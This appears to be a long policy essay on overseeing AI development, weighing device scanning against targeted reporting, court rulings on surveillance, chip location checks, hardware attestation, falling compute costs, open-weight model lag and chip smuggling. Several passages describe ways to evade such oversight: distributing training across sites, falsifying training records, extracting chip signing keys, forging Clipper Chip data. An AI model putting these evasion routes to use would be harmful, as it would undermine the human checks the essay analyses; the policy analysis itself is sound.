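One worry is that governments would expand the list of what phones search for. Once every phone can search for one kind of picture, only a policy decision stops it from searching for another, and a software update could extend the search to text or speech. Some governments would want to look for political opponents or gay people.

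They also worry that other people could exploit the scanners. Phones are less secure than a company's servers, so putting a scanner on each one gives criminals and foreign spies billions of new places to attack. A violent husband with access to his wife's phone could also try to misuse its scanner. The people who run such a system are another weak point. French and Dutch police took over Encrochat, a messaging app popular with drug dealers, by getting control of the server that sent out its updates. A hostile state could do the same to a scanner that everyone had to install.

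These arguments are strong against scanning everyone's devices but weaker against scanning on a company's own servers, where the data's owner has already handed it over and a single security team can protect it.

#### The EU's proposal

The European Union has been arguing about phone scanning since May 2022, when the European Commission proposed a law that critics call Chat Control. The first draft would have covered end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read, by searching them on people's devices. The European Parliament rejected this, and after years of negotiation the member states did too (Rudl, *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, 2026).

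Until 3 April 2028, temporary EU rules let companies choose to search messages that aren't end-to-end encrypted. The previous rules expired on 3 April 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU agrees to reinstate temporary rules for detecting child abuse online*, and the EU reinstated them in July with one change. Bluewin's *EU Reaches Consensus on "Chat Monitoring"* reports that the old rules also allowed scanning on a phone before a message was encrypted, which the new ones prohibit.

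Negotiators haven't agreed on a permanent law. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community, describes where they stood in late November. They had provisionally excluded encrypted messages. At least nine governments wanted to let companies look for known images, new images and grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online to abuse them. Parliament wanted to allow searches only for known images, only of particular users, and only with approval in advance.

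On 1 December, a leaked document showed that Ireland, which was leading the talks for the member states, had proposed removing the explicit protection for encrypted messages. The German Bar Association warned that this could let companies scan on people's devices after all, according to netzpolitik.org's *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*. The negotiators had planned to finish on 8 December, but as of 2 December it was far from certain that they would.

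Supporters of scanning have a strong case that the problem is large. According to Punto Informatico's *Deepfake AI e streaming di abusi sui minori diventano reati*, reports of online child sexual abuse rose from one million in 2010 to more than 23 million in 2025. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that keeps fingerprints of abuse images, told the Irish government that children would be at risk without a quick agreement, as O'Keeffe reports in *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law* (2026). But the number of reports doesn't show how many led to an arrest or protected a child. Abelson and colleagues complained in 2021 that nobody published proper figures on this, although Facebook alone had reported over 20 million suspected cases in a year.

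More than 600 scientists have signed an open letter against scanning everyone. According to TechRadar's *Chat Control*, they argue that people can easily evade the fingerprinting of known images, and that nobody can currently build a detector of new images or grooming with an error rate below a few per cent. The foundation's technology chief calls such criticisms misconceptions, and its head of policy says that searching only suspects would be a mistake given the scale of the abuse.

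#### How far the comparison with AI goes

Monitoring AI use would carry nearly all the security risks of scanning for forbidden images. The monitor would need to see what people type into a model and what they get back, so anyone who broke into it could see that too. Officials would also be tempted to add to the list of forbidden subjects, as they might with a list of images.

Monitoring AI would probably be less accurate than Apple's system, which looked for a fixed list of images that are illegal to possess in many countries. The closest equivalent for AI is a list of known models. But retraining a model, or compressing it to fit on a smaller machine, changes its weights, so the new version may no longer match the original's fingerprint. Running a model is also usually legal, so a match would be weak evidence of the owner's intent.

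Looking for dangerous conversations is more like looking for grooming. The monitor would have to work out what someone meant, and it might have to do so using only the phone's own processor. Abelson and colleagues describe a list of about 5,000 words for drugs and guns that Europol, the EU's police agency, uses to search text. They expect that using such a list to search everyone's phones would flag hunters, gun collectors and writers. An AI monitor could similarly flag biology students and people hired to test companies' security. If it wrongly flagged 3% of devices, about the rate the scientists' letter would lead you to expect, the earlier example would produce 150 million false alarms instead of 5 million.

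Phones and desktop computers also differ in who controls the software. Apple decides what software an iPhone can run, so it could install a scanner that most customers couldn't remove. Someone with a desktop computer and a free operating system can change or delete almost any program on it, and those computers are better than phones at running large models. To stop people from removing the monitor, a government would have to build it into the hardware, which would take years and leave out every machine already sold.

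The main difference in favour of AI monitoring is that a miss could do more harm. Someone who thinks a black ball is close could reasonably accept intrusions that European lawmakers have rejected as a way to catch child abusers. But the monitor would have to run on nearly every machine in every country, because an attacker would need only one machine without it.

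## Proportionality: how the law weighs each design, and what targeted oversight still costs

A government that monitored every device would be searching billions of innocent people to find a few dangerous ones. European and American courts have already ruled on laws that work this way, mostly laws about phone records. Their rulings show what judges count as an intrusion and what they will accept as justification for one. They therefore help to test the third premise of the argument for targeted oversight, that watching a few stages is far less intrusive, far less expensive and far less prone to error than watching every device.

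### The proportionality test in Europe

European courts use proportionality to decide whether a government may limit a basic right such as privacy. The limit must have a clear basis in law, and the court then asks four questions:

1. Does the measure serve a legitimate aim, such as preventing serious crime?
2. Is it suited to that aim? It has to help, but it doesn't have to work every time.
3. Is it necessary? It fails if a less intrusive measure would work about as well.
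4. Is the gain worth the intrusion?

EU law also protects the "essence" of each right, which a government can't take away however much it would gain.

The EU's Court of Justice went through these questions in *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014). An EU directive made telecom companies keep records of who contacted whom, when and from where, for six months to two years. The records didn't include what people said, so the court found that the directive left the essence of privacy intact. The court also accepted that fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim and that the records would help, even though criminals could use services that the directive didn't cover.

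The directive failed because it wasn't limited to what was necessary. It covered people with no connection to any crime, and it set no proper limits on which officials could see the records. The court declared it invalid. Later rulings clarified what governments may do instead:

| Case | What the government did | What the court decided |
|---|---|---|
| *Tele2 Sverige* (2016) | Sweden and Britain had their own laws on keeping phone records | Governments can't require records on everyone to fight crime, but can require targeted ones for serious crime |
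| *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) | France and Belgium required records on everyone, and France also analysed them automatically | Both are possible for a limited time, against a serious, genuine threat to national security that is present or foreseeable |
| *La Quadrature du Net* (2024) | A French agency matched internet addresses to the names of suspected copyright infringers | This is lawful if the data can't reveal details of someone's private life; otherwise a court or independent body must approve it first |
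| *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024) | Russia made messaging services store messages and help the security services decrypt them | This violated the right to private life |

*Podchasov* came from the European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU. Russian officials had demanded that Telegram help decrypt the messages of a few terrorism suspects. Telegram replied that it couldn't do this without weakening encryption for all its users, and the court found that weakening everyone's encryption would be disproportionate.

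The same court accepted in *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021) that governments may intercept communications in bulk if they have strong safeguards, though it found Britain's inadequate. So European law on mass surveillance is less uniform than opponents sometimes suggest.

### Searches and business records in the United States

American judges ask two questions instead of those four. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, so they ask whether officials carried out a search and, if so, whether it was reasonable. A reasonable search usually requires a warrant that says specifically what officials are looking for. People have traditionally had little protection for information they give to a company, such as bank records.

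In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court made an exception for records of where a person's phone has been. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains that *Carpenter* concerned days or months of records about a suspect, which left it unclear whether the exception covered a few hours of records.

The US Supreme Court answered that question in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). Police investigating the robbery of a credit union in Virginia had no suspect, so they obtained a warrant for Google's data on every phone within 150 metres of the building around the time of the crime. Google first gave them anonymous data on 19 accounts. According to the National Law Review's *Your Location Data Is Now Your Own* (2026), police then chose nine accounts for a closer look and learned the names behind three, without going back to a judge.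 One of the three was Okello Chatrie, who later pleaded guilty.

The court ruled six to three that the police had carried out a search. It said the Fourth Amendment applies however little information officials take, rejecting the government's argument that a couple of hours of data was too little to count. It also rejected the argument that Chatrie gave up his privacy by letting Google collect the data. People use Google's location history as a kind of private journal and don't store it there for Google to read.

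The court didn't decide whether the warrant was valid, so it is still unclear how many innocent people a single warrant can cover. Justice Samuel Alito complained in dissent that nothing in the opinion would affect the outcome of Chatrie's case, as Fritze (2026) reports in *Police must obtain a warrant when seeking sweep of cellphone location data*. Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, a law professor quoted by Jacobs in *The Supreme Court just ruled that police need a warrant to use*, thinks the decision will help people argue that other kinds of mass surveillance also require a warrant.

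Businesses have less protection. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld rules that made banks keep records and report cash transactions above $10,000. Justice Lewis Powell agreed with the result but warned that a significant extension of the reporting would raise difficult constitutional questions.

*City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) concerned a city law that let police read a hotel's guest register on demand. The court left in place the duty to keep a register, but objected that an owner who refused an officer could face arrest without first having a chance to ask a neutral official to review the demand.

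### Scanning every device

No court has ruled on a law that monitors AI in any of the ways compared here, so any prediction of how a court would rule relies on analogy.

A law requiring every device to scan what people type into AI models would have a legitimate aim if it were meant to prevent an engineered pandemic. After *Digital Rights Ireland*, the fact that some attackers could use an unmonitored machine probably wouldn't count much against it. But the law would cover nearly everyone, as the directive did, and it would also extend to content, which the directive left alone. In a 2015 case brought by the privacy campaigner Max Schrems, the Court of Justice said that giving officials general access to the content of people's communications violates the essence of privacy. A conversation with a program on your own phone isn't quite the same as a message to a friend, but many people would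 consider it more private.

Supporters of device monitoring would do best to rely on the national security exception. If Bostrom is right that a technology could let one person destroy a city, the threat would be as serious as any the court had in mind. But the exception has a time limit. A government can meet it when ordering phone companies to keep records they already have, because it can cancel the order after a few months, but it can't put monitors in billions of devices for that short a time. Bostrom himself says a surveillance system takes years to build, so the government would have to start before it knew of any particular threat.

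In the United States, *Chatrie* makes it hard to defend a scanner by arguing that it scans each person only briefly. A warrant covering every phone in the country could hardly be specific enough to be valid.

A simple register of devices would intrude much less, but it would help so little against an attack that a government would struggle to justify it.

### Checks on large cloud customers

Suppose a law required cloud companies to identify any customer who rented more than 10,000 advanced chips, and to report the customer's name, owner and total use to the government. Nearly all of these customers would be companies, and the reports wouldn't include their data. Such reports would be much closer to the targeted records the court allowed in *Tele2 Sverige*, and a government could reasonably say it had no less intrusive way to find an unknown frontier developer.

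Egan and Heim add that cloud companies already count the hours each customer uses a chip in order to bill them. Anyone with that number can estimate the total operations. The two conclude that their scheme wouldn't require privacy trade-offs, which is a slight overstatement. Sastry and colleagues, who include both Egan and Heim, acknowledge that reports on customers' use could reveal sensitive information about companies or individuals. For example, a competitor who saw a report that a drug company had suddenly rented 20,000 chips would learn that it probably had a large new project.

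*Chatrie* also weakens the argument that a government may take whatever a company already has, since Google already had the location data. The better argument is that a bill for computing reveals very little about anyone's private life, and the Supreme Court still distinguishes revealing records, such as a phone's location, from ordinary bank records.

The law firm article *Supreme Court Ruling Creates New Opportunities to Challenge Government Data Requests*, in the National Law Review, argues that *Chatrie* gives businesses stronger grounds to resist broad demands for digital records. This is plausible if officials ask for files a customer has stored in the cloud, but much less plausible if they ask how many chips the customer rented.

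*Patel* also suggests that if officials want to inspect a cloud company's customer records, the company should be able to challenge the demand before it faces a penalty for refusing. This would rarely slow down early warning, because a large training run takes weeks or months.

### Reports from frontier developers

Reporting by developers involves the fewest people. A developer's test results and security plans aren't part of anyone's private life, and outsiders often have no other way to learn about them. A court applying the proportionality test would probably uphold a duty to report them confidentially to a regulator.

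American developers might have a stronger case against publishing it. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people and companies speak. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies publish reports on how they handled subjects such as hate speech and disinformation. A report that a model passed or failed a hacking test is much more factual, so the ruling may not help developers, but it gives states a reason to keep the required reports factual.

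The analysis changes if officials read transcripts. The transcripts METR's team studied after the July attack came from OpenAI's own agents, but a regulator who collected customers' chatbot transcripts in bulk would face most of the objections to scanning every phone.

### What targeted oversight still costs

Even a lawful system can do damage if the information it collects gets out. Frontier developers increasingly keep the size of their training runs secret, in some cases from most of their own staff. Sastry and colleagues note that these details could help a rival work out how much it would need to spend to catch up. Cloud companies also say little about how their largest data centres operate. An office holding all this information would be an obvious target for spies, especially if it also kept reports on what the most dangerous models could do.

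Some of the offices involved are poorly equipped to protect it. Ball wrote in 2025 that the Bureau of Industry and Security used outdated computer systems and that Congress hadn't given it the money to do its job properly. Under the November 2026 rule, the bureau receives the monthly reports on chip shipments.

#### Capture and political power

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator starts to serve the interests of a group it deals with instead of the public. It doesn't require bribery. Developers know far more about their models than officials do, so officials tend to defer to them. METR's investigators had to rely on OpenAI for their computing, which shows how easily investigators can come to depend on developers.

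Ball worries at least as much about other groups. AI threatens the income of lawyers, doctors and teachers, who are politically powerful, and a single regulator with broad authority would give them one place to lobby for slower progress. They might ask for a rule requiring a licensed professional to check any AI output that competes with the profession's work. Under his own plan, private overseers would compete and developers could choose the most lenient overseer, a danger he recognises and tries to guard against.

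Regulatory capture is less of a problem when a regulator can only collect information, because a lobbyist gains much more from influencing who gets a licence than from influencing what must be reported. This is a good reason to keep monitoring and restriction in separate laws, and preferably in separate agencies.

Sastry and colleagues raise the larger fear that a government with central control over computing could use it to suppress dissent. Targeted oversight creates some of this danger even without a licensing power. Officials who know about every large training run know which companies to threaten, and a company that depends on government contracts might give in easily.

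#### How a fixed line catches more people

The $10,000 limit in the American bank rules stayed the same for more than 50 years. When the rules were new, $10,000 was worth over $70,000 in today's money, so a rule written for very large cash payments came to cover the sale of a used car.

Limits on computing could come to cover more data centres and developers much faster. Each new generation of chips lets a smaller data centre reach the limit in the November export rule, and more developers pass the threshold of 10^26 operations every year.

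A threshold that moves with the frontier would solve much of this, but only while the most capable models are also the largest. Caputo warns that if developers find other ways to improve their models, regulators will have to follow many more companies using different methods. The rules would be more likely to miss dangerous companies or burden harmless ones. Oversight would gradually become less targeted, and the third premise would get weaker every year.

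### The dispute over monitoring inside chips

Some proposals would put the monitor in the chip itself. Ball describes a small additional processor that tracks the main chip's location and security. It could also examine what the main chip was computing for signs of misuse. This would help developers of open-weight models, who can't monitor the copies that other people run.

Ball still rejects the idea. He calls a chip that examines computations "a government-mandated security vulnerability" at the very least, and at worst a way for the government to watch all AI computing on such chips. American phone companies must have a system that lets police tap calls, and he points out that Chinese hackers got into their networks at least partly through that system. He also expects monitored chips to push some users into an underground market.

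Nvidia took a similar position in August 2025. BusinessLive's *Nvidia urges US against location verification, reiterates its chips have no backdoors* (2025) reports that China's government had summoned the company a week earlier over American proposals to track chips. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* compared a remote off switch to a car dealer keeping a control for the buyer's parking brake. The company did not object to optional software that customers control.

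The company's main example was the Clipper Chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt phone calls while keeping a copy of the keys for investigators. The next year, the researcher Matt Blaze found that users could forge the data investigators needed to find the right key, and so use the government's encryption without letting the government listen. A chip that monitors AI could fail in the same way if the people officials are looking for evade the monitoring while honest users accept the security risk.

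These objections are very strong against an off switch or a processor that reads computations. They are much weaker against a chip that proves its location, because a hacker who broke into the location system would learn where the chip is but couldn't read the customer's data. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that security specialists think location checks can work without compromising a chip's security or its users' confidentiality.

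Nvidia now seems to accept at least part of this view, since its tracking software is no longer optional for some foreign cloud companies.

Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the Chip Security Act, says Nvidia had already told him privately that it could meet the bill's requirements. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that Nvidia hasn't confirmed this and, by Foster's account, put nothing in writing. In March, an industry association that includes Nvidia had called the requirements untested and possibly unworkable. The bill would accept inspections or sworn statements as well as signals from the chip, and wouldn't let anyone switch a chip off.

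However, Foster also plans to introduce a stricter bill next year. It would require a licence to operate advanced chips, and each chip would have to check its licence before connecting. If the government could withdraw the licence, this would work much like the off switch that Nvidia warned about. Because the same congressman supports both location checks and licensing, critics have some evidence for their fear that the checks will lead to remote control.

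### The five guardrails

Sastry and colleagues recommend five guardrails for any policy that governs AI through computing power:

1. Leave out small-scale AI computing and chips that aren't for AI.
2. Use methods and technology that protect privacy.
3. Use controls on computing only for harms that justify action in advance.
4. Review the thresholds and the list of controlled technology at least once a year.
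5. Put limits and procedures in the law, such as public comment on new rules, protection for whistleblowers, an internal inspector, review by courts and public reports.

Excluding small users does the most to protect ordinary people's privacy, because people who don't rent large clusters don't appear in the records. Annual reviews address the problem of fixed thresholds if someone acts on the findings. Limiting what officials can request would reduce the damage from a leak, because the government would hold less information.

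The November 2026 export rule follows this advice only in part. It does not cover phones and laptops, but it counts even small customers towards a data centre's total. It also took effect before the public could comment. There may have been good reasons to hurry, but data centre operators had to comply with the rule even if they noticed a mistake in it.

The guardrails are weakest against a government that wants to abuse its power, since a legislature can repeal them and officials can ignore them. That danger is far greater with device monitoring. An abusive government could use records on 300 large customers to threaten some companies, but with a scanner on every phone it could find its critics. So the third premise holds for privacy even without perfect safeguards. It is less secure for small cloud companies, which would pay for customer checks under targeted oversight and might pay nothing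 if the government monitored devices instead.

### Proving one fact about a workload

An inspector may need to know whether a company trained a model with more than 10^25 operations, but not what data it used or how the model works. Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem when a country is willing to show that it has dismantled a warhead but not how it built one. Engineers have developed "information barriers" that measure an object and show the inspector only whether it passed.

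Sastry and colleagues suggest that chips could do the same and give a regulator a single bit of information, a yes or a no. It might work like this:

1. The regulator and the developer agree on a short checking program, and both read its code.
2. The chip runs the program in a protected area that the data centre's staff can't read or change.
3. The chip calculates a fingerprint of the program and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer put inside.
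4. The program reads the records of the training run, adds up the operations and answers yes or no. The chip signs the answer as well.
5. The regulator checks both signatures and learns that the agreed program gave this answer.

The answer is only as good as the training records. Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check them in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). During training, the chips would regularly save a fingerprint of the model's weights. Afterwards, an inspector would pick some stretches of the run at random, and a computer that both sides trust would repeat them to see whether the fingerprints matched. If the developer had falsified a share *f* of the stretches and the inspector checked *k* of them, the chance of catching at least one would be:

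chance of detection = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

If 1% of the stretches are falsified and 300 are checked, the chance of catching at least one falsified stretch is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. For a long run, this chance hardly depends on the total number of stretches, so a huge run needn't take many more samples than a small one. But the method can't find a training run on chips that the developer never mentioned, so the regulator would still need sales records and location checks to know that it had the full list of chips.

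The secret key is another weak point, because the owner of a data centre can open its servers. With an attack called TEE.fail, published in October 2025, someone with physical access could extract signing keys from a server's main processor using equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attack also undermined the protection on connected Nvidia chips.

Zero-knowledge proofs avoid this problem by mathematically proving that a statement is true without revealing why, so the regulator doesn't have to trust the chip. But they are extremely slow. In 2024, a system called zkLLM took up to 15 minutes to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had been run correctly once, and training a frontier model takes far more computation than a single run.

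Privacy also depends on how many questions officials can ask. Twenty yes-or-no answers can pick out one possibility from a million, so a regulator with unlimited questions could reconstruct much of what the system was supposed to hide. The law would have to specify the questions in advance.

By late 2026, only the simplest parts of this were in regular use. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that developers have demonstrated location checks on H100s, whose identity can be verified cryptographically. Nvidia's tracking software can verify its newer chips this way, but it can't show how large a model someone trained on them.

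A government that needs to know now whether a training run exceeded the limit can send an inspector with a legal duty of secrecy. The inspector could read the training records at the developer's office and report only yes or no.

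## What escapes targeted oversight, and the replies

An inspector can visit only the developers and data centres that officials know about. Someone could still train a dangerous model with too little compute to attract attention, run one that another developer has published, or use unrecorded chips. The fourth premise of the argument for targeted oversight is that other means can deal with these cases in time. Whether that is true depends on how much escapes oversight and how soon.

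### How quickly a dangerous model gets cheaper to train

Developers need less compute each year to reach the same level of capability, because they keep finding better training methods and better data. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates of the yearly reduction that range from 3-fold to 60-fold. If the compute needed falls *r*-fold each year, the time it takes to fall to a tenth is:

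years = log 10 ÷ log *r*

Suppose training a model with a dangerous capability takes 10^26 operations today, which is California's threshold. The table shows when the compute needed would fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25, and when someone with very few chips could train such a model. An H100 running at 30% of its top speed on 16-bit numbers does about 9.4 × 10^21 operations in a year.

| Yearly fall in compute | Below 10^25 operations | Possible with 16 H100s in a year | Possible with one H100 in a year |
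|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 5.9 years | 8.4 years |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 3.6 years | 5.2 years |
| 16-fold | 0.8 years | 2.3 years | 3.3 years |
| 60-fold | 0.6 years | 1.6 years | 2.3 years |

Lawmakers can respond to the first of these changes by lowering the threshold, but they have no similar response to the last. *The Closing Window* concludes that governing AI through compute would probably stop working if a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

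The estimates differ so much partly because they measure different things. The 3-fold figure comes from Ho and colleagues, who studied models from 2012 to 2023 and counted only pre-training. The range of 16-fold to 60-fold comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of AI much smarter than people. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers 2023 to 2025, includes post-training, and draws a line through the models that were the most efficient of their time.

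Estimates of how quickly the compute needed falls also depend on which models are compared. Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, after training that used an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 operations, a figure Epoch calls speculative. Less than six months later, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.5 scored 148 with about an eleventh of that compute, which puts it below the EU's threshold. Comparing only these two models would imply that the compute needed falls more than 100-fold a year. But most of the apparent saving existed before GPT-5 came out, since Alibaba's Qwen3-235B had scored 146 two weeks earlier with even less compute than Kimi.

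Two other studies got lower figures. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the source of the 6-fold estimate, also puts models on a common scale and looks for later ones that match an earlier score with less compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates about 3.5-fold a year. It tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete, works out how much of the improvement extra compute can explain, and attributes the rest to better methods. The 3.5-fold figure includes post-training, but the study measured the effect of compute on only two model families, Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1.

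There is another reason not to trust the table's right-hand column too much. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it measured, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes made between 2017 and 2023: the switch to transformers, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. Both help large training runs much more than small ones. If most progress is like this, someone with one chip will benefit less than the trend suggests.

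On the other hand, Epoch AI suspects that most of the recent gains come from better data, and anyone who obtains a good dataset can use it. Epoch also warns that relaxing some of the assumptions behind these estimates could change them by nearly a factor of ten. A government should probably plan for a fall faster than 3-fold, since that figure leaves out post-training, but a law that depended on any one of these numbers would be hard to defend.

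### Cheap danger and an expensive frontier

Better methods also help the largest developers. A company that can train last year's model for a sixth of the price will usually spend the savings on a more capable one, so frontier models stay expensive to train. The top score on Epoch AI's index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Officials who watch the biggest developers should therefore keep seeing new capabilities first, as Ball expects.

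That is an advantage in relative capability, but an older model remains as capable as it was, and each year more people can afford to train one like it.

How much it helps defenders to have better models than attackers depends on the harm. In hacking it helps a lot, because defenders can use the newest models to find flaws before attackers with older models do. It helps much less against a virus, because a better model doesn't protect anyone until somebody has turned its advice into vaccines, masks or cleaner air.

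### How far behind open-weight models are

An attacker doesn't have to train anything if a developer has already published a suitable model. Several groups have measured how long it takes open-weight models to match the best closed ones:

| What the test measured | Who measured it | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months on average |
| Hacking, July 2026 | AISI | 4 to 7 months |
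| Hacking, October 2026 | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months |
| General ability of models that fit on one gaming card, August 2025 | Epoch AI | 6 to 12 months |

The four-month figure may be too short. Epoch also found an average gap of eight points on its index, and at 14 points a year the frontier takes about seven months to advance that far. The June issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. The newsletter Interconnects points out that such comparisons give an incomplete picture because they use simple, standard set-ups instead of the software that models were trained to work with.

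The results on hacking are more useful for early warning. Britain's AI Security Institute tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In the 32-step attack on a simulated company network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a lag of six to ten months.

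The open models were also cheaper to run. One attempt at the network cost about $85 with either version of Claude, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, although V4-Pro didn't get as far. Safeguards hardly slowed the testers.

The American government's testing centre, CAISI, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but judged it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

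In August, Z.ai announced a successor, GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one test of this skill. Because it considered the model so capable, Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. On a broader measure, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the frontier. Counting back from August, that matches the frontier in early 2026, before Claude Mythos Preview appeared.

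Running a model on an ordinary computer is harder, because the model has to be small. A gaming card costing less than $2,500 could still run models that matched the frontier of six to twelve months earlier, according to Epoch's August 2025 analysis, which Longterm Wiki reproduces. Developers are more likely to tune small models than large ones for particular tests, so the real lag may be longer. Even if it were two years, the owner of such a card would be almost impossible to find without monitoring every device.

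Distillation, or training on another model's answers, probably shortens all of these lags. It's hard to say by how much, because developers seldom reveal whose answers they used. Because distillation depends on someone else having built the frontier model first, it spreads dangerous capabilities but is unlikely to produce one that officials haven't already seen elsewhere.

### Chips missing from the records

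Smuggling is the largest known gap in chip records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is about a third of China's computing power but only 3% of the world's.

Epoch made this estimate in two ways. It first added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing from legitimate sales, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then scaled up that total, assuming that about a quarter of smuggling is detected. For the second estimate, it multiplied the estimated number of sellers in China's grey market by how many chips each one sells. The two medians were about 530,000 and 700,000. The weakest part of the calculation is the share of smuggling that investigators detect, which Epoch thinks could be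 from 10% to 80%.

CNAS (2025), an American think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. A September 2026 comparison of customs records in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* is also consistent with smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

American prosecutors allege that employees of one server maker, Supermicro, diverted $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, which Epoch estimates is equivalent to about 141,000 H100s. If they were all in one data centre, they could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about four weeks. But most smuggled chips are probably in smaller groups, since many grey-market sellers deal in dozens or hundreds at a time.

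Chip smuggling into China is weaker evidence about a reporting system than it seems, because the buyers were evading a ban. If they could have bought the chips by filling in a form, few would have paid a smuggler. People who wanted to hide a dangerous project would still have a reason to avoid the form, but they are a much smaller market.

A developer could also spread a training run over many sites so that none looked large. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, using computers on three continents. By the usual formula this took 6 × 10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of California's threshold. Spreading the work out doesn't reduce the number of chips needed, and slow connections between the sites usually increase it. Sales records would still show most of the chips, but a rule that covered only large data centres could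 miss them.

### Reply one: watch smaller clusters

If dangerous models are getting cheaper, a government could simply watch smaller groups of chips. The most detailed plan of this kind comes from MIRI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a treaty led by the United States and China with these limits:

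- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 operations.
- Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations need approval and monitoring.
- Nobody may keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

The treaty would also track new chips from the factory. Notes on a version of the treaty, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggest watching the production of high-bandwidth memory and processors, and the later steps of packaging chips and assembling servers. Some of the same processes also make smartphone chips, but inspectors could easily tell those from AI chips. The notes suggest banning the production of new AI chips altogether if smuggling makes this tracking unworkable.

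This proposal goes well beyond monitoring, because it would ban training above 10^24 operations. Models that anyone can already download, such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, took more than that to train. The monitoring would still exclude phones and laptops. But it would start at 16 H100s, which fit in two servers, so it would reach university departments and small companies that have never built anything near the frontier.

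The limit on clusters would also be quite easy to get around. At 30% of top speed, a cluster of 16 H100s would need almost seven years to do 10^24 operations. Seven such clusters working together could do it in about a year, if communication between them added no delay. MIRI examined covert training across many sites in April 2026.

The limit would also have to keep falling, which is an even bigger problem. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), another treaty proposal, would let an international agency lower its compute limit as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues calculate that if the compute needed falls 3-fold a year, so does the size of cluster that inspectors must watch. A limit of 16 chips would then fall to a single chip in about two and a half years, or in just over a year and a half if the compute needed fell 6-fold a year.

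Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and say that it would be morally undesirable anyway. They would instead prohibit research that makes general AI more capable, to stop the compute requirement from falling. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research, and they propose checking on these people through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

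So oversight would have to widen to cover single devices unless governments can also stop people from having certain ideas, or at least from working on them. That would seriously restrict science. Such a restriction might also fail without warning, because progress is uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the invention of the transformer alone reduced the compute needed about 7-fold.

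Scher and colleagues defend the plan by arguing that superhuman AI could cause human extinction, and someone who puts the chance of that at 10% could reasonably accept that defense. But the plan is meant to prevent the creation of dangerous models, so it works poorly against a hacking model that people have already downloaded. They admit that once a model can cause a catastrophe just by running, governments would need more invasive controls.

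### Reply two: use the warning to prepare

Sastry and colleagues, among others, would use the time before a capability spreads to build defences. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) sorts such defences into three kinds: avoiding a harmful use, defending against it and repairing the damage. To prepare for cyberattacks, for example, a hospital could take old machines off the internet, install updates sooner and keep paper records so that it can still treat patients after an attack.

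There is good evidence that software companies can use the time well. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, says in *The zero-days are numbered* that defenders finally have a chance to win decisively, now that AI models can help them find flaws. The July 2026 issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* reports a spike in disclosed flaws after Claude Mythos Preview appeared. The security expert Bruce Schneier relays that Microsoft fixed a record of about 570 flaws in July, about 620 in August and about 972 in September.

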